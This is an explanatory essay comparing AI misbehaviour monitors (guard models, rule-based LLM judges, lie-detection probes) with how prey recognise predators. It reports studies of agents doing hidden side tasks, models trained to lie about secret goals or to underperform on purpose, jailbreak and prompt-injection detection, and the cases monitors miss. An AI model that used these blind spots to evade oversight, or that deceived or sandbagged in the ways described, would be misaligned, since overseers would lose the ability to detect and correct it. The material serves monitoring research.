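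## Is there a common sign of misbehaviour that also marks new kinds?

The types of falsehood that Ying and colleagues studied had something in common. If all misbehaviour shared a sign that harmless behaviour lacked, a monitor that had learned the sign could catch kinds it was not trained on. Ecologists have looked for a similar shared sign in the smell of predators.

### The smell of a meat-eater

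Digesting meat might leave the same chemicals in the urine, droppings and fur of every carnivore. Prey that feared those chemicals would recognise even an unfamiliar predator. One candidate is 2-phenylethylamine, which binds to an odour receptor in rats and mice and makes them avoid its source without training. It is plentiful in the urine of several carnivores and scarce or undetectable in that of many plant-eaters.

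Carthey, Bucknall and colleagues (2017), in *Novel predators emit novel cues*, point out that this evidence comes only from the urine of placental mammals, the group that includes cats, dogs and rodents. They add that no compound isolated from predators has frightened every prey animal researchers tried it on. Australia's native prey evolved mostly with marsupial predators, whose ancestors separated from those of placental mammals about 160 million years ago. If the two groups smell different, that could explain why some Australian prey ignore the scent of introduced predators.

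To find out, Carthey and colleagues collected about 200 samples of urine, droppings and body odour from four placental predators (dingoes, dogs, foxes and cats) and three marsupial ones (tiger quolls, eastern quolls and Tasmanian devils). For body odour, they left a cotton towel in each animal's bedding for 14 nights. They then measured the chemicals in the air above each sample and compared the mixtures.

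The measure of difference, R, is about 0 when samples from different groups are as alike as samples from the same group, and 1 when every difference between the groups is larger than every difference within them. Between marsupials and placentals, R was 0.536 for urine, 0.365 for droppings and 0.243 for bedding, all statistically significant. No single compound explained more than 2.6% of the difference between any two groups, and it took 52 compounds to explain half the difference in urine.

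Dingoes and dogs were the only species that smelled alike in all three kinds of sample. This fits the finding that Sydney's bandicoots, which have long experience of dingoes, avoid dogs but not cats. Carthey and colleagues think that prey learn or evolve to recognise a predator's whole mixture of chemicals, so they may fail to recognise a predator with a new mixture.

Their results do not rule out a common sign, however. The analysis measured differences, so a compound that all seven predators gave off in equal amounts would not show up in it. A search for a general sign of danger would also need samples from plant-eaters, to check that they lack it, and a test of whether prey respond to it. Wallach's finding that heavier prey are warier doesn't help, because it doesn't identify the cue they react to.

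### Written rules for an LLM judge

An LLM judge does not seem to be limited to known cases. Its developer can write a general rule, such as "the assistant must not deceive the user", and the judge can apply it to lies that nobody has thought of yet. If this works, the failures of guard models trained on known misbehaviour matter much less.

Feng and colleagues included a judge of this sort in MOOD. They fine-tuned the pre-trained Gemma 2 9B only to follow general instructions, with no examples labelled safe or unsafe. They then gave it a constitution, a written set of principles, and asked it to score each conversation from 0 (an extreme violation) to 100 (full compliance). The table compares the recall of this judge and the guard model built on the same pre-trained model, both at a false alarm rate of 1%.

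| Kind of misbehaviour | Guard model | Judge with a constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar to the guard model | 90.8% | 50.1% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 13.8% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 20.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 33.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 10.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 14.7% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Average of the seven new kinds | 31.3% | 13.6% |

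The judge caught less than half as much of the new misbehaviour as the guard model did. This may be partly because it occasionally gave very low scores to ordinary safe conversations, which Feng and colleagues say forced them to set a strict threshold. Keeping the false alarm rate at 1% means that only about 21 of the 2,160 safe conversations can score below the threshold. Suppose the judge gives 21 of them a score below 25. The threshold then has to be about 25, and a scheming conversation that scores 30 gets through, even if nearly all the safe conversations score above 80.

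The judge clearly beat the guard model on hidden tool use. The judge had not trained on function calls labelled "safe", so this result fits the explanation that the guard model learned to treat such calls as a sign of safety. On missing tools and insecure code, the judge did little better than the 1% that random flagging would catch.

A model with nine billion parameters and no safety training is a poor stand-in for the judges that developers use now. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RePolicy*, tested much stronger ones on 7,369 records of AI agents at work, taken from six benchmarks. They reported F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct):

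F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude Sonnet 4.6, with one general safety instruction, averaged 84.2 out of 100, while six guard models averaged between 20 and 42. The general model did much better than the specialised ones, the reverse of MOOD's result. But most of the six were designed to check conversations and had not been trained for this task. A small guard model built for agents averaged 79.7.

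Jiang and colleagues also trained a judge of their own to work from written policies. It is a model with four billion parameters, and it goes through four steps:

1. It reads the record of what the agent did, with a list of policies and a short description of when each applies.
2. It chooses the policies that seem relevant and receives their full text.
3. It writes out its reasoning.
4. It gives a verdict of safe or unsafe.

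The researchers first trained it on more than 20,000 artificial records, each with the right policy, an explanation and a verdict. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for choosing the right policy and reaching the right verdict. Training raised its average F1 from 58.5 to 88.2, higher than Claude Sonnet's.

A version trained without choosing policies kept most of that gain, averaging 85.8, so the labelled records probably account for most of it. When a record did not fit any existing policy, Jiang and colleagues revised the policies or added a new one, so their rules cover the misbehaviour in the training data by design. None of the six benchmarks tests a kind of misbehaviour that they deliberately left out of that data. One benchmark contains only unsafe records, so a judge that flagged everything would have scored 100 on it.

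A fair test would remove one kind of misbehaviour from both the training records and the policies, then measure how much of it the judge catches under the remaining general rules. Without such a test, a high score for a judge that works from written rules does not show how well the judge copes with new kinds of misbehaviour.

One advantage of rules is that a developer can change them quickly. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained judges to apply whatever rules the user supplies at the time. Their training data included examples in which the rules changed, because the same action can be acceptable under one policy and a violation under another. Their four-billion-parameter judge was right 89.3% of the time on one benchmark and 71.8% on another. With a judge like this, a developer can write a rule against a new kind of misbehaviour without retraining anything, but only after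 someone has discovered it.

A broad rule can cover misbehaviour that nobody has discovered, but the judge must then work out what counts as a violation. *ConsisGuard* (2026), which also trains a judge to reason from a written constitution, warns that gaps or ambiguities in the constitution can still cause failures. Anthropic's blocking monitor was instructed to allow normal security exercises, and it may have failed in this way on the incident that looked most like one.

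### Knowing falsehoods

Lying is another possible common sign. An agent that cheats on a task or pursues its own goal usually has to hide this from someone, so a monitor that could detect lies in general might catch many kinds of misbehaviour. There is evidence that different forms of deception shift a model's activations in different directions, which suggests that a simple probe will struggle to detect lies in general. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tried more varied training data and more complex probes in *Telling FIBS*.

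They set out to detect knowing falsehoods, statements that a model makes but believes to be false. This definition does not depend on the model's intentions, which are hard to establish, and it excludes statements that are true but misleading.

Some knowing falsehoods are evident from the transcript, for example when a tool reports an error and the model says that it succeeded. Hollinsworth and colleagues call these contextual. Others, which they call introspective, can be identified only by knowing more about the model. If a model denies having a hidden goal, the transcript alone does not show whether the denial is a lie. The researchers trained their probes on contextual falsehoods because these are much easier to collect and the same examples can be used with any competent model. They then tested the probes on both types.

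Their dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, each with its own subject or format. Half the transcripts end in a falsehood. About three quarters come from existing datasets, to which the researchers added a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply. The label depends on whether the reply is true.

| Model's first answer | Its reply to the follow-up question | Label |
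|---|---|---|
| Honest | "Yes" | Truthful |
| Honest | "No" | Falsehood |
| Deceptive | "Yes" | Falsehood |
| Deceptive | "No" | Truthful |

A probe can't get these labels right just by detecting that the first answer was deceptive, or that the reply was "No", because each occurs with both labels. Mitchell and colleagues separated diet from species in their damselfish experiments for the same reason. The rest of FIBS includes lies models told in games or under pressure, and cases where an assistant misreports what a tool did. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

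The follow-up question also lets a lie detector check actions that involve no statement at all. To check one step of an agent's work, the researchers do the following:

1. They add a question to the transcript, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?"
2. They fill in "No." as the model's answer and record the probe's score.
3. They replace this with "Yes." and record the score again.
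4. They subtract the second score from the first.

If the agent has done something it was not asked to do, and knows it, then it knows "No." is false and "Yes." is true, so the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers should be large. For example, if the probe gives 0.8 to "No." and 0.1 to "Yes.", the step scores 0.7. If a harmless but odd transcript raises both scores to 0.6, the difference is zero.

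### Four probes and two tests

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four probe designs, which all read activations from the same six layers of the watched model. For the largest Qwen3.5 model, the simplest design has about 25,000 trainable parameters and the most complex has 7.3 million.

They tested the probes on SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two sets of tasks for AI agents. In some runs, the agent also had secret instructions to do a second task the user had not asked for. Once an agent had started the hidden task, every later step counted as misbehaviour. The table gives recall on SHADE-Arena at a 1% false alarm rate for two of the three largest agents.

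| Probe | How it works | Recall, Kimi K3 | Recall, Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | Averages six linear probes, one per layer, that read a single token | 16.4% | 45.6% |
| MLPEnsemble | Does the same with six small neural networks | 30.5% | 39.2% |
| EFC | Combines the layers and measures how their features vary together across the final question and answer | 64.5% | 29.1% |
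| Axial | Uses a small transformer to relate tokens to one another, then layers | 61.2% | 29.9% |

The two designs that read many tokens did far better on Kimi K3 but worse on Nemotron-3 Ultra, so a developer could not safely pick a design from results on another company's model.

The best probes had an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best LLM judges that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap in recall could be much larger. On the same BashArena steps, taken from runs by the largest Qwen3.5 model, the EFC probe caught 73% of the misbehaviour at a 1% false alarm rate, while Claude Haiku 5.5, the judge with the AUROC of 97.6%, caught 35%.

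Another judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, had the same problem with thresholds as MOOD's judge. On BashArena, between 5% and 12% of harmless steps received its highest score of 100, including steps where its provider blocked the request, which the researchers counted as 100. No threshold could bring the false alarm rate down to 1%, although Sol's AUROC was between 92% and 96%. Part of the probes' advantage may come from their finer scores, and a judge that gave finer scores might close some of the gap. Judges that also read the agent's reasoning might do better too.

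FIBS contains lies and honest statements, not agents with hidden tasks, so the tests do show that the probes carried over to a very different setting. But the researchers used the test sets to make two choices that a developer could not make in advance for a new kind of misbehaviour:

- They set each probe's threshold using the harmless steps in the test itself. The threshold that gives 1% false alarms on FIBS could give a different rate on an agent's work.
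- On BashArena they asked, "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" The more general question gave too many false alarms in long runs. The specific one raised AUROC by 3 to 7 percentage points on two of the agents and by up to 12 on the third.

On SHADE-Arena, where they used the general question, the wording made little difference for the largest models.

When Hollinsworth and colleagues increased the training data from 39,000 to about 153,000 transcripts, AUROC on SHADE-Arena rose for all four probes on all three of the largest agents. Nine of the 12 gains were statistically clear. Most were under one percentage point, though there was little room for improvement where AUROC was already close to 100%. Misbehaviour by larger models was also easier to detect. The EFC probe caught 14% of it in the smallest Qwen3.5 model (two billion parameters) and 73% in the largest.

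### Lies about a hidden goal

Lies that leave no evidence in the transcript are the hardest test of whether a probe can detect a model saying what it knows is false. Earlier in 2026, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from UK AISI, reported that probes did badly on such lies. It also described a problem with how people build these tests. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or repeat it as a reflex, and then it isn't lying. The paper surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them believed the truth they were supposed to be hiding.

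So Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models of their own, each with a secret behaviour that it denied when asked. One assumed that the user was a woman, for example, and another made up citations in answers about AI safety. They counted a denial as a lie only if the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth. They also checked whether the model's belief affected other tasks. The model that assumed its user was a woman chose feminine word endings when asked to translate a sentence into French.

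They compared four detectors. The table gives median results for lies that a model told because its instructions said to, and for the trained models' lies. (Balanced accuracy is 50% for guessing.)

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instructed true and false statements | 85% | 52% | 75% |
| Probe trained on replies to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% | 75% |
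| Classifier that uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 62% |

The fourth detector, an LLM judge that read the model's reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 82% on the trained lies. It had an unfair advantage, because the researchers had selected lies that the reasoning revealed. They acknowledge that this is hard to avoid, since proving that a model is lying requires a way to detect the lie.

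The first probe had an AUROC of 75%, but it did barely better than guessing at the threshold the researchers had set using ordinary text.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their own probes on seven of these models and an eighth they had trained. They compared each model's denials of a goal it had with its denials of goals it did not have. The same words could be a lie from one model and the truth from another, so a monitor that read only the final answers could not reliably tell lies from true denials. The axial probe's AUROC was above 90% for five of the eight models and 81% and 83% for two more. It was 63% for the remaining model, which deliberately did badly at maths.

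Recall was much less impressive. At a false alarm rate of 2%, the probe caught a median of 40% of the lies, with a range of 5% to 94% across models. It also performed about as well as a simpler method, in which the researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and measured how likely it was to admit the lie, whatever it replied. The simpler method had a median AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe.

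In a separate comparison designed to be closer to the earlier study, the axial probe's median AUROC was 94%, against 75% for Cooney and colleagues' better probe. Better training data or the probe's design could explain the improvement. Simple probes that read one layer, trained on the same FIBS data, had medians between 74% and 86% depending on the layer, so the axial probe's more complex design accounts for about half the gap or more. The two studies also differed in their questions and honest examples, and Hollinsworth and colleagues did not separate these effects.

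The researchers suspect that the model that did badly at maths was not always lying. When they first had it answer a maths question badly and then asked about its goal, the probe's AUROC rose from 63% to 93%. The bad answer may have reminded the model of what it does. If so, some of the "lies" in the original test were statements the model believed, though the researchers came up with this explanation only after the probe had failed.

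Their eighth model shows more clearly that a belief can depend on context. They trained it to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers and to behave normally with users on a free plan. When the model's instructions described the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94% of its false denials at a false alarm rate of 2%. When they described a free-plan user, the probe caught 2% of the denials. The model has no such goal with free users, so its denial may be sincere, and a developer who questioned it only in that setting would find nothing wrong.

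### Misbehaviour without a lie

Some of the misbehaviour in MOOD involves no lying. An assistant that gives dangerous instructions to a user who asked for them could truthfully answer "No" if researchers asked whether it had done anything the user did not ask for. Asking whether the reply could cause harm might work better, but the developer would have to choose that question with this kind of misbehaviour in mind. A model that writes insecure code without noticing the flaw, or believes its own flattery, would also not be lying if it denied doing anything wrong.

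Hollinsworth and colleagues also describe nearly all of FIBS as simple tests or situations that would be unrealistic for a leading model in use, and only 5.5% of the transcripts include written reasoning. They trained and tested their probes only on models whose weights are public, because a probe needs access to a model's activations. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI could train similar probes on their own models, but outside researchers cannot check how well those probes would work.

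False alarms add up over a long task. Harmless BashArena runs by the largest Qwen3.5 model averaged 78 steps. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 54% of harmless runs of that length would contain at least one. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend probes for monitoring risky models, but say more research is needed on how to use them when false alarms are a problem.

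## Does training on more kinds of misbehaviour help?

MOOD's guard models were trained on one broad kind of misbehaviour, harmful replies in conversation. Commercial monitors are trained on many kinds, which could help them catch a new kind. The new kind may resemble one they were trained on, as forged invoices resemble forged receipts. Or the mixture may teach a broader rule that no single kind teaches. For example, a monitor trained on forged receipts, false praise and secret emails might learn that misleading the user is wrong, and so catch an assistant that lies about having tested a program.

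Resemblance helps only with misbehaviour close to the known kinds, whereas a broader rule could also cover kinds that nobody has thought of.

### Six narrow monitors and one broad one

Feng and colleagues separated the two effects by adding some of MOOD's test sets to the training data. For each kind of misbehaviour, they compared two conditions:

- **Union:** Six monitors each train on the original data plus one of the other six kinds. A conversation counts as caught if any of the six monitors flags it.
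- **All-but-one:** A single monitor trains on the original data plus all six other kinds.

If the missing kind resembles one of the six, that helps the monitors in both conditions. Only the all-but-one monitor learns from the six kinds together, so if it catches clearly more than the union, it has learned something extra from the mixture. The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B. The last column shows how many of the six Gemma and Qwen models did better in the all-but-one condition.

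| Kind left out | Original guard model | Union | All-but-one | Models that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% | 6 of 6 |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% | 4 of 6 |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% | 2 of 6 |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 4 of 6 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% | 2 of 6 |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% | 0 of 6 |
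| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Average | 31.3% | 47.0% | 51.8% | |

For hidden tool use, for example, adding jailbreaks to the training data raised recall from 2.8% to 20.8%. Adding missing tools instead raised it to 12.3%, and adding scheming to 10.8%. The other three kinds made little difference. Together, the six narrow monitors caught 23.5% of the 1,488 test conversations, or about 350. The all-but-one monitor caught 40.7%, or about 606, so it must have flagged at least 256 that all six narrow monitors missed.

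Missing tools show the opposite pattern, with nearly all the improvement coming from one similar kind of misbehaviour, hidden tool use. The monitor trained only on hidden tool use caught 28.4% of missing-tool cases, as many as all six narrow monitors together, and training on all the kinds together added only about two points.

Scheming was the only kind of misbehaviour for which the all-but-one monitor did better than the union on every model, by between 5 and 34 percentage points. For hidden tool use, it did better on all three Gemma models but worse on the two larger Qwen models. For controlling behaviour, it did worse than the union on all six models, and on two of them it also did worse than the original guard model. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied training data alone.

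### Two problems with the comparison

The comparison favours the union because each of the six narrow monitors has its own false alarm rate of 1%. Together they could flag up to 6% of safe conversations, while the all-but-one monitor flags 1%. Mixing may therefore have a small benefit even where the two conditions tie. Feng and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, and some of the results look unstable. On Gemma 2 27B, adding jailbreaks left recall on hidden tool use at 2.4%, slightly below the original guard model's 3.1%, while adding missing tools raised it to 26.4%. On the 9B model, adding jailbreaks helped more than adding missing tools.

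The other problem is that the all-but-one monitor may have learned to flag unusual conversations rather than misbehaviour. This could make the gains look better than they are. The monitor trains on between 8,000 and 9,700 extra conversations, compared with at most 2,203 for a narrow monitor, and all the extra conversations are unusual and labelled unsafe. A monitor that flags anything unusual would catch scheming, but it would also flag harmless replies that contain written reasoning. The 1% false alarm rate would not reveal this, because Feng and colleagues measured it on ordinary safe conversations. Running the all-but-one monitors on MOOD's harmless Swahili conversations would be a simple first check.

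Tests on attacks against language models also show that resemblance to training examples can help a monitor recognise a new attack. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a detector trained on one jailbreak method could recognise another from the same group. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), a classifier did almost perfectly on each of three types of jailbreak when researchers left that type out of its training. All three belonged to one group, so the other two were still in the training data. A developer who tests a monitor this way should leave out the whole group, because otherwise the test measures only how well the monitor handles variations on attacks it was trained on.

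### A lesson with four odours

Damselfish that had learned to fear one wrasse also feared some of its relatives. In *Coral Reef Fish Rapidly Learn to Identify Multiple Unknown Predators*, Mitchell, McCormick and colleagues (2011) tested what damselfish learn from several species at once. They mixed the odours of four fish from four families: two predators (a dottyback and a lizardfish) and two species harmless to damselfish (a triggerfish and a butterflyfish). Young damselfish smelled the mixture once, together with either alarm cue or plain seawater. The next day the experimenters tested each damselfish on a single odour, either one of those four or that of an unfamiliar species (a predatory wrasse or a harmless goby).

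Damselfish that had received the alarm cue fed much less when they smelled any of the four species in the mixture. They reacted as strongly to the two harmless species as to the predators. They did not react to the goby or the wrasse, although the wrasse eats young reef fish. With 15 fish for each combination of lesson and odour, the experiment could have missed a weak reaction, but there was no sign of one.

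So the damselfish had learned to fear four particular species, but not predators or unfamiliar fish in general. They had little chance of learning a rule about predators. The same alarm cue accompanied both predators and harmless fish, and all six species had eaten squid, so the damselfish could not tell them apart by diet. Training with alarm cue alongside some odours but not others would have let them compare the two. To match MOOD's experiment, the biologists would also need groups of damselfish trained on one odour each, to see whether training on the mixture changes how fish react to a fifth species.

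### Can one predator preserve defences against another?

Variety might also help an animal keep defences it already has. Blumstein's (2006) multipredator hypothesis is that defences against different predators are linked, for instance genetically, so natural selection by one predator preserves the whole set. Prey should then still recognise a predator that has disappeared as long as others remain, and a single one may be enough. According to *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté*, the remaining predator could even belong to a different archetype, so prey hunted only by eagles might still recognise a mammalian predator.

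Much of the support comes from kangaroos and wallabies. Species that lost all their predators seem to have lost their defences quickly, while those that lost only one or two mostly kept them. On Kangaroo Island in South Australia, tammar wallabies have had little contact with mammalian predators since the island separated from the mainland about 9,500 years ago (Blumstein 2000), but wedge-tailed eagles still hunt them. *Insular tammar wallabies (Macropus eugenii) respond to visual but not acoustic cues* reports that these wallabies thumped their feet in alarm and stopped feeding when they saw a stuffed fox, but did not respond to predator sounds, even the eagles' calls.

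Blumstein, Ferando and Stankowich (2009), in *A test of the multipredator hypothesis*, ran a similar experiment on 24 marmots in Colorado. Wolves had been gone from the state since the 1930s, but coyotes, foxes and eagles still hunted the marmots. The researchers unveiled life-size photographs 20 metres from a pile of food. Marmots spent more time hiding after they saw a wolf than after they saw a coyote or a small African antelope, the control. This fits the hypothesis, but the evidence is weak. The differences were only just significant, the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, and an overall test found no significant effect of the photographs on hiding when it was considered by itself. The study also included no marmots from a place without predators, so it cannot show that the remaining predators preserved the response.

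In *Deep evolutionary experience explains mammalian responses to predators*, Atkins, Blumstein and colleagues (2016) studied burrowing bettongs, small marsupials living in a fenced reserve with eagles and monitor lizards but no mammalian predators. The bettongs did not react to a model fox. They seemed to look around and flee more near a model dog, but neither trend was statistically significant. Atkins and colleagues count this as support for the hypothesis, but it could equally reflect the bettongs' long history with thylacines, extinct dog-shaped marsupial predators, or a more recent period when people kept dogs on the bettongs' home islands.

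*What Need for Speed?*, a study of island lizards, compared places with and without predators. Lizards sprinted fastest on islands with mammalian predators and slowest on islands with no predators. Their speed was in between on islands where the only predators were not mammals, so other predators preserved only part of the defence. However, speed helps against many attackers, so this result doesn't show whether the lizards would recognise a cat.

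*Overcoming the phantoms of the past* offers a rival explanation, that a defence may persist simply because keeping it burdens the animal little. California ground squirrels can still recognise rattlesnakes in places that rattlesnakes left more than 70,000 years ago. The best way to decide between the two explanations is to study prey that have lost every predator, because only the multipredator hypothesis predicts that they will lose even the defences that burden them little.

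The hypothesis is about old defences, so it suggests a different experiment on monitors from the one in MOOD. Developers could remove one known kind of misbehaviour from the data they use to update a monitor, keep several others, and measure whether recall on the removed kind drops.

### More variety with the same amount of data

Adding new kinds of misbehaviour to a training set usually makes the set bigger too, so either change could explain a gain. In *GuardNet* (2026), researchers removed some of the data sources used to train a detector of attacks on language models, and its F1 score fell by about 0.16. But the removal also left the detector with less training data, and the test set had only 50 prompts.

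Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes improved when they added training transcripts from all 28 families in FIBS. In a further experiment, they trained 640 probes on the largest Qwen3.5 model, varying the number of families but keeping the total number of transcripts the same. They tested these probes on SHADE-Arena, where some agents had a hidden task.

Training on more families of misbehaviour helped only a little. With 6,000 transcripts, probes trained on several families sometimes did better than those trained on one, typically by 2 to 5 percentage points of AUROC. With 39,000 transcripts, using 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most half a point. Adding transcripts without adding families improved every probe design.

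This is the best evidence against the idea that variety matters more than quantity, but the 28 families are less varied than they might seem. They all contain knowing falsehoods and differ mostly in subject and format, and Natarajan and colleagues found that the subject of a lie affects a probe much less than the type of deception does. Hollinsworth and colleagues also could not test a single family at 39,000 transcripts, because none has more than about 7,500.

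Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, varied the quantity and variety of training data separately, using kinds that differ more. A prompt injection is text that tries to make a language model disobey the developer's instructions. It is an attack on the model, not misbehaviour by it, but training a detector raises the same problem. Akhi trained a small classifier on 4,212 prompts, leaving out attacks written in code, attacks split into pieces and a few attacks in other languages. The classifier was 100% accurate on new prompts of the types it was trained on, but only 75.5% accurate on a test in which most of the attacks, though not most of the prompts, were of the missing types. Training on a quarter of the data gave 76.2% on that test, so quadrupling the number of examples of the same types did not improve accuracy.

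Akhi then added 24 examples of the coded and split attacks. Accuracy on a test of those attacks and ordinary harmless prompts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%, and adding 120 examples did no better. This shows that a few examples of a missing kind can help more than thousands of familiar ones, but not that variety helps with unseen kinds, because those attacks were no longer new to the classifier.

The improvement had a drawback that the first test could not detect, because the test contained no harmless prompts in code. Akhi wrote some in codes that the classifier had not seen in training. The table shows the classifier's results on them.

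| Classifier | Malicious coded prompts flagged | Harmless coded prompts flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the 24 examples | 23.3% | 8.0% | 0.7 |
| With the 24 examples | 96.0% | 90.7% | 0.4 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that the classifier became no better at telling malicious coded prompts from harmless ones. It had learned to flag almost every coded prompt. All the coded prompts in its training data were attacks, so flagging them was never a mistake during training. The unsafe conversations that Feng and colleagues added to MOOD's training data could have had the same effect.

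In the earlier example of 1,000 transcripts, harm and hostility always go together, so four rules fit the data, and all four would still fit if more transcripts of the same sort were added. A single polite deception labelled "harmful" rules out "flag what is hostile" and "flag what is both harmful and hostile". Ruling out the last wrong rule, "flag what is harmful or hostile", takes a hostile but harmless example, such as the villain's lines. More variety therefore helps when it separates features that always occur together in the existing data, which requires harmless examples as well as harmful ones. Real conversations have far more than two features, so a developer can rule out only the shortcuts that someone has thought to look for or that the added examples happen to expose.

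## Should a monitor treat whatever is unfamiliar as dangerous?

A monitor that cannot recognise a new kind of misbehaviour might still detect that it is new. It could then act as a novelty detector and flag every conversation that differs from its training data, whether or not it is harmful. Some animals show a similar wariness of anything unfamiliar, which biologists call neophobia. Unlike generalisation of recognition, neophobia does not require the new thing to resemble a known danger.

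### How danger makes prey wary of new things

In 2013 Brown and colleagues exposed young fish and amphibian larvae to the scent of injured members of their own species several times a day for four days. As *Living in a risky world* describes the results, these animals then took fright at any new odour, while animals kept in safer conditions did not. The experimenters had not paired the scent with any particular predator, so the animals had learned only that their surroundings were dangerous. Thapa, Salahinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Background predation risk induces anxiety-like behaviour and predator neophobia in zebrafish*, found the same effect in another species. (Neophobia is why Chivers and colleagues waited nine days before testing their tadpoles from dangerous pails.)

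According to *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia*, animals from risky habitats are typically more neophobic (fearful of unfamiliar things), and captive fish that met predator cues early in life survived better in the wild. Neophobia may have helped these fish, but early exposure to danger can change other behaviour too. A neophobic animal also misses meals and wastes energy fleeing harmless things, and lasting fear can keep it under stress.

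### When one defence covers several dangers

Brilot, Bateson and colleagues (2012), in *When Is General Wariness Favored in Avoiding Multiple Predator Types?*, used a mathematical model to study a narrower form of wariness. A bird feeding on the ground may face a cat or a hawk. It can keep feeding, fly into a tall tree to escape a cat, or fly into dense cover to escape a hawk. They asked whether the bird should also become quicker to flee from a possible cat when hawks become more common, a response they call general wariness.

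They found that general wariness is worthwhile when the wrong defence is still better than none. In the model's basic settings, the bird loses 1 unit by fleeing, or 10 if it fails to escape a predator. Suppose there is an 8% chance that a hawk is near and an 8% chance that a cat is, but never both. If the bird keeps feeding, it loses 1.6 units on average. If dense cover protects it only from hawks, it loses 1.72 units on average by flying there, so it should keep feeding. If the cover protects it from both predators, it loses only 1 unit, so it should flee.

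According to the model, if each defence works against only one predator, a bird that finds it hard to tell two predators apart should choose the defence that suits the more likely one and ignore the other. The researchers had expected that prey should show general wariness in this case too.

Few experiments have tested this, and Brilot and colleagues describe the support as tentative. Vervet monkeys, for example, have different alarm calls for leopards and eagles, which require different escapes. Monkeys that repeatedly heard one call with no predator present stopped reacting to it and to other calls about the same class of predator, but still reacted to calls about the other class.

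A flag from a novelty detector does not identify the kind of misbehaviour, so it helps only if the response works against many kinds. Pausing an agent until a person has checked its work could stop both a data leak and the deletion of a database, whereas blocking outgoing email would stop only the leak.

### A threshold for raising the alarm

How suspicious must a conversation look before a monitor should flag it? Let *p* be the share of conversations that contain misbehaviour, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. For any piece of evidence *x*, such as a monitor's score, the rule is to flag the conversation when

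P(*x* | bad) / P(*x* | harmless) > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*F* / *M*)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the evidence is in bad conversations than in harmless ones. The rule follows from comparing the average costs of the two choices:

1. Letting the conversation through costs P(bad | *x*) × *M* on average.
2. Flagging it costs P(harmless | *x*) × *F* on average.
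3. Flagging is therefore better when P(bad | *x*) / P(harmless | *x*) is greater than *F* / *M*.
4. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio in step 3 equals the likelihood ratio multiplied by *p* / (1 − *p*). Dividing both sides by *p* / (1 − *p*) gives the rule.

The term (1 − *p*) / *p* is the number of harmless conversations for each bad one, so the rarer misbehaviour is, the stronger the evidence has to be. The term *F* / *M* lowers the threshold when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. With no evidence either way, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the rule reduces to the earlier one, that prey should hide whenever *p* is above *F* / (*F* + *M*).

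Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih (2017), in *Predicting behavioural responses to novel organisms*, state the rule with a separate payoff for each combination of danger and action. This makes clear that *M* is the harm a correct alarm prevents, which may be less than the harm the misbehaviour does. If the flag comes too late to change anything, *M* is zero and no evidence would justify flagging.

Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is bad and that a miss does as much harm as 1,000 false alarms. The monitor should then flag a conversation only if the likelihood ratio is above 9,999 / 1,000, or about 10. If half the bad conversations are unfamiliar but only 1% of the harmless ones are, unfamiliarity has a likelihood ratio of 50, and the monitor should flag whatever is unfamiliar. If the developer then launches the system in a new country and 20% of harmless conversations become unfamiliar, the ratio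 falls to 2.5, and unfamiliarity alone no longer justifies flagging a conversation.

A novelty detector cannot calculate this ratio by itself. It learns how common an input would be among familiar conversations, but it has no examples of new misbehaviour to show how common the same input would be among those. It also lacks information about how much harmless traffic will be unfamiliar.

### Old risks and new cues

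Ehlman and colleagues used detection theory to model how prey with different histories respond to an introduced predator. As expected, the prey responded poorly to predators that did not closely resemble familiar ones. A history with more abundant or more varied native predators could reduce the harm from some introduced predators, but under some conditions it increased that harm.

Under the threshold rule, whether prey flee depends on both past risk and the new cue. Suppose prey from a dangerous place flee when a cue's likelihood ratio is above 2, and prey from a safe place flee when it is above 10. Both groups judge the ratio by the predators they already know. If an unfamiliar predator's cue has a ratio of 5, only the prey from the dangerous place flee. If its cue is more typical of harmless animals and has a ratio of 0.5, neither group flees, so the lower threshold gives no protection.

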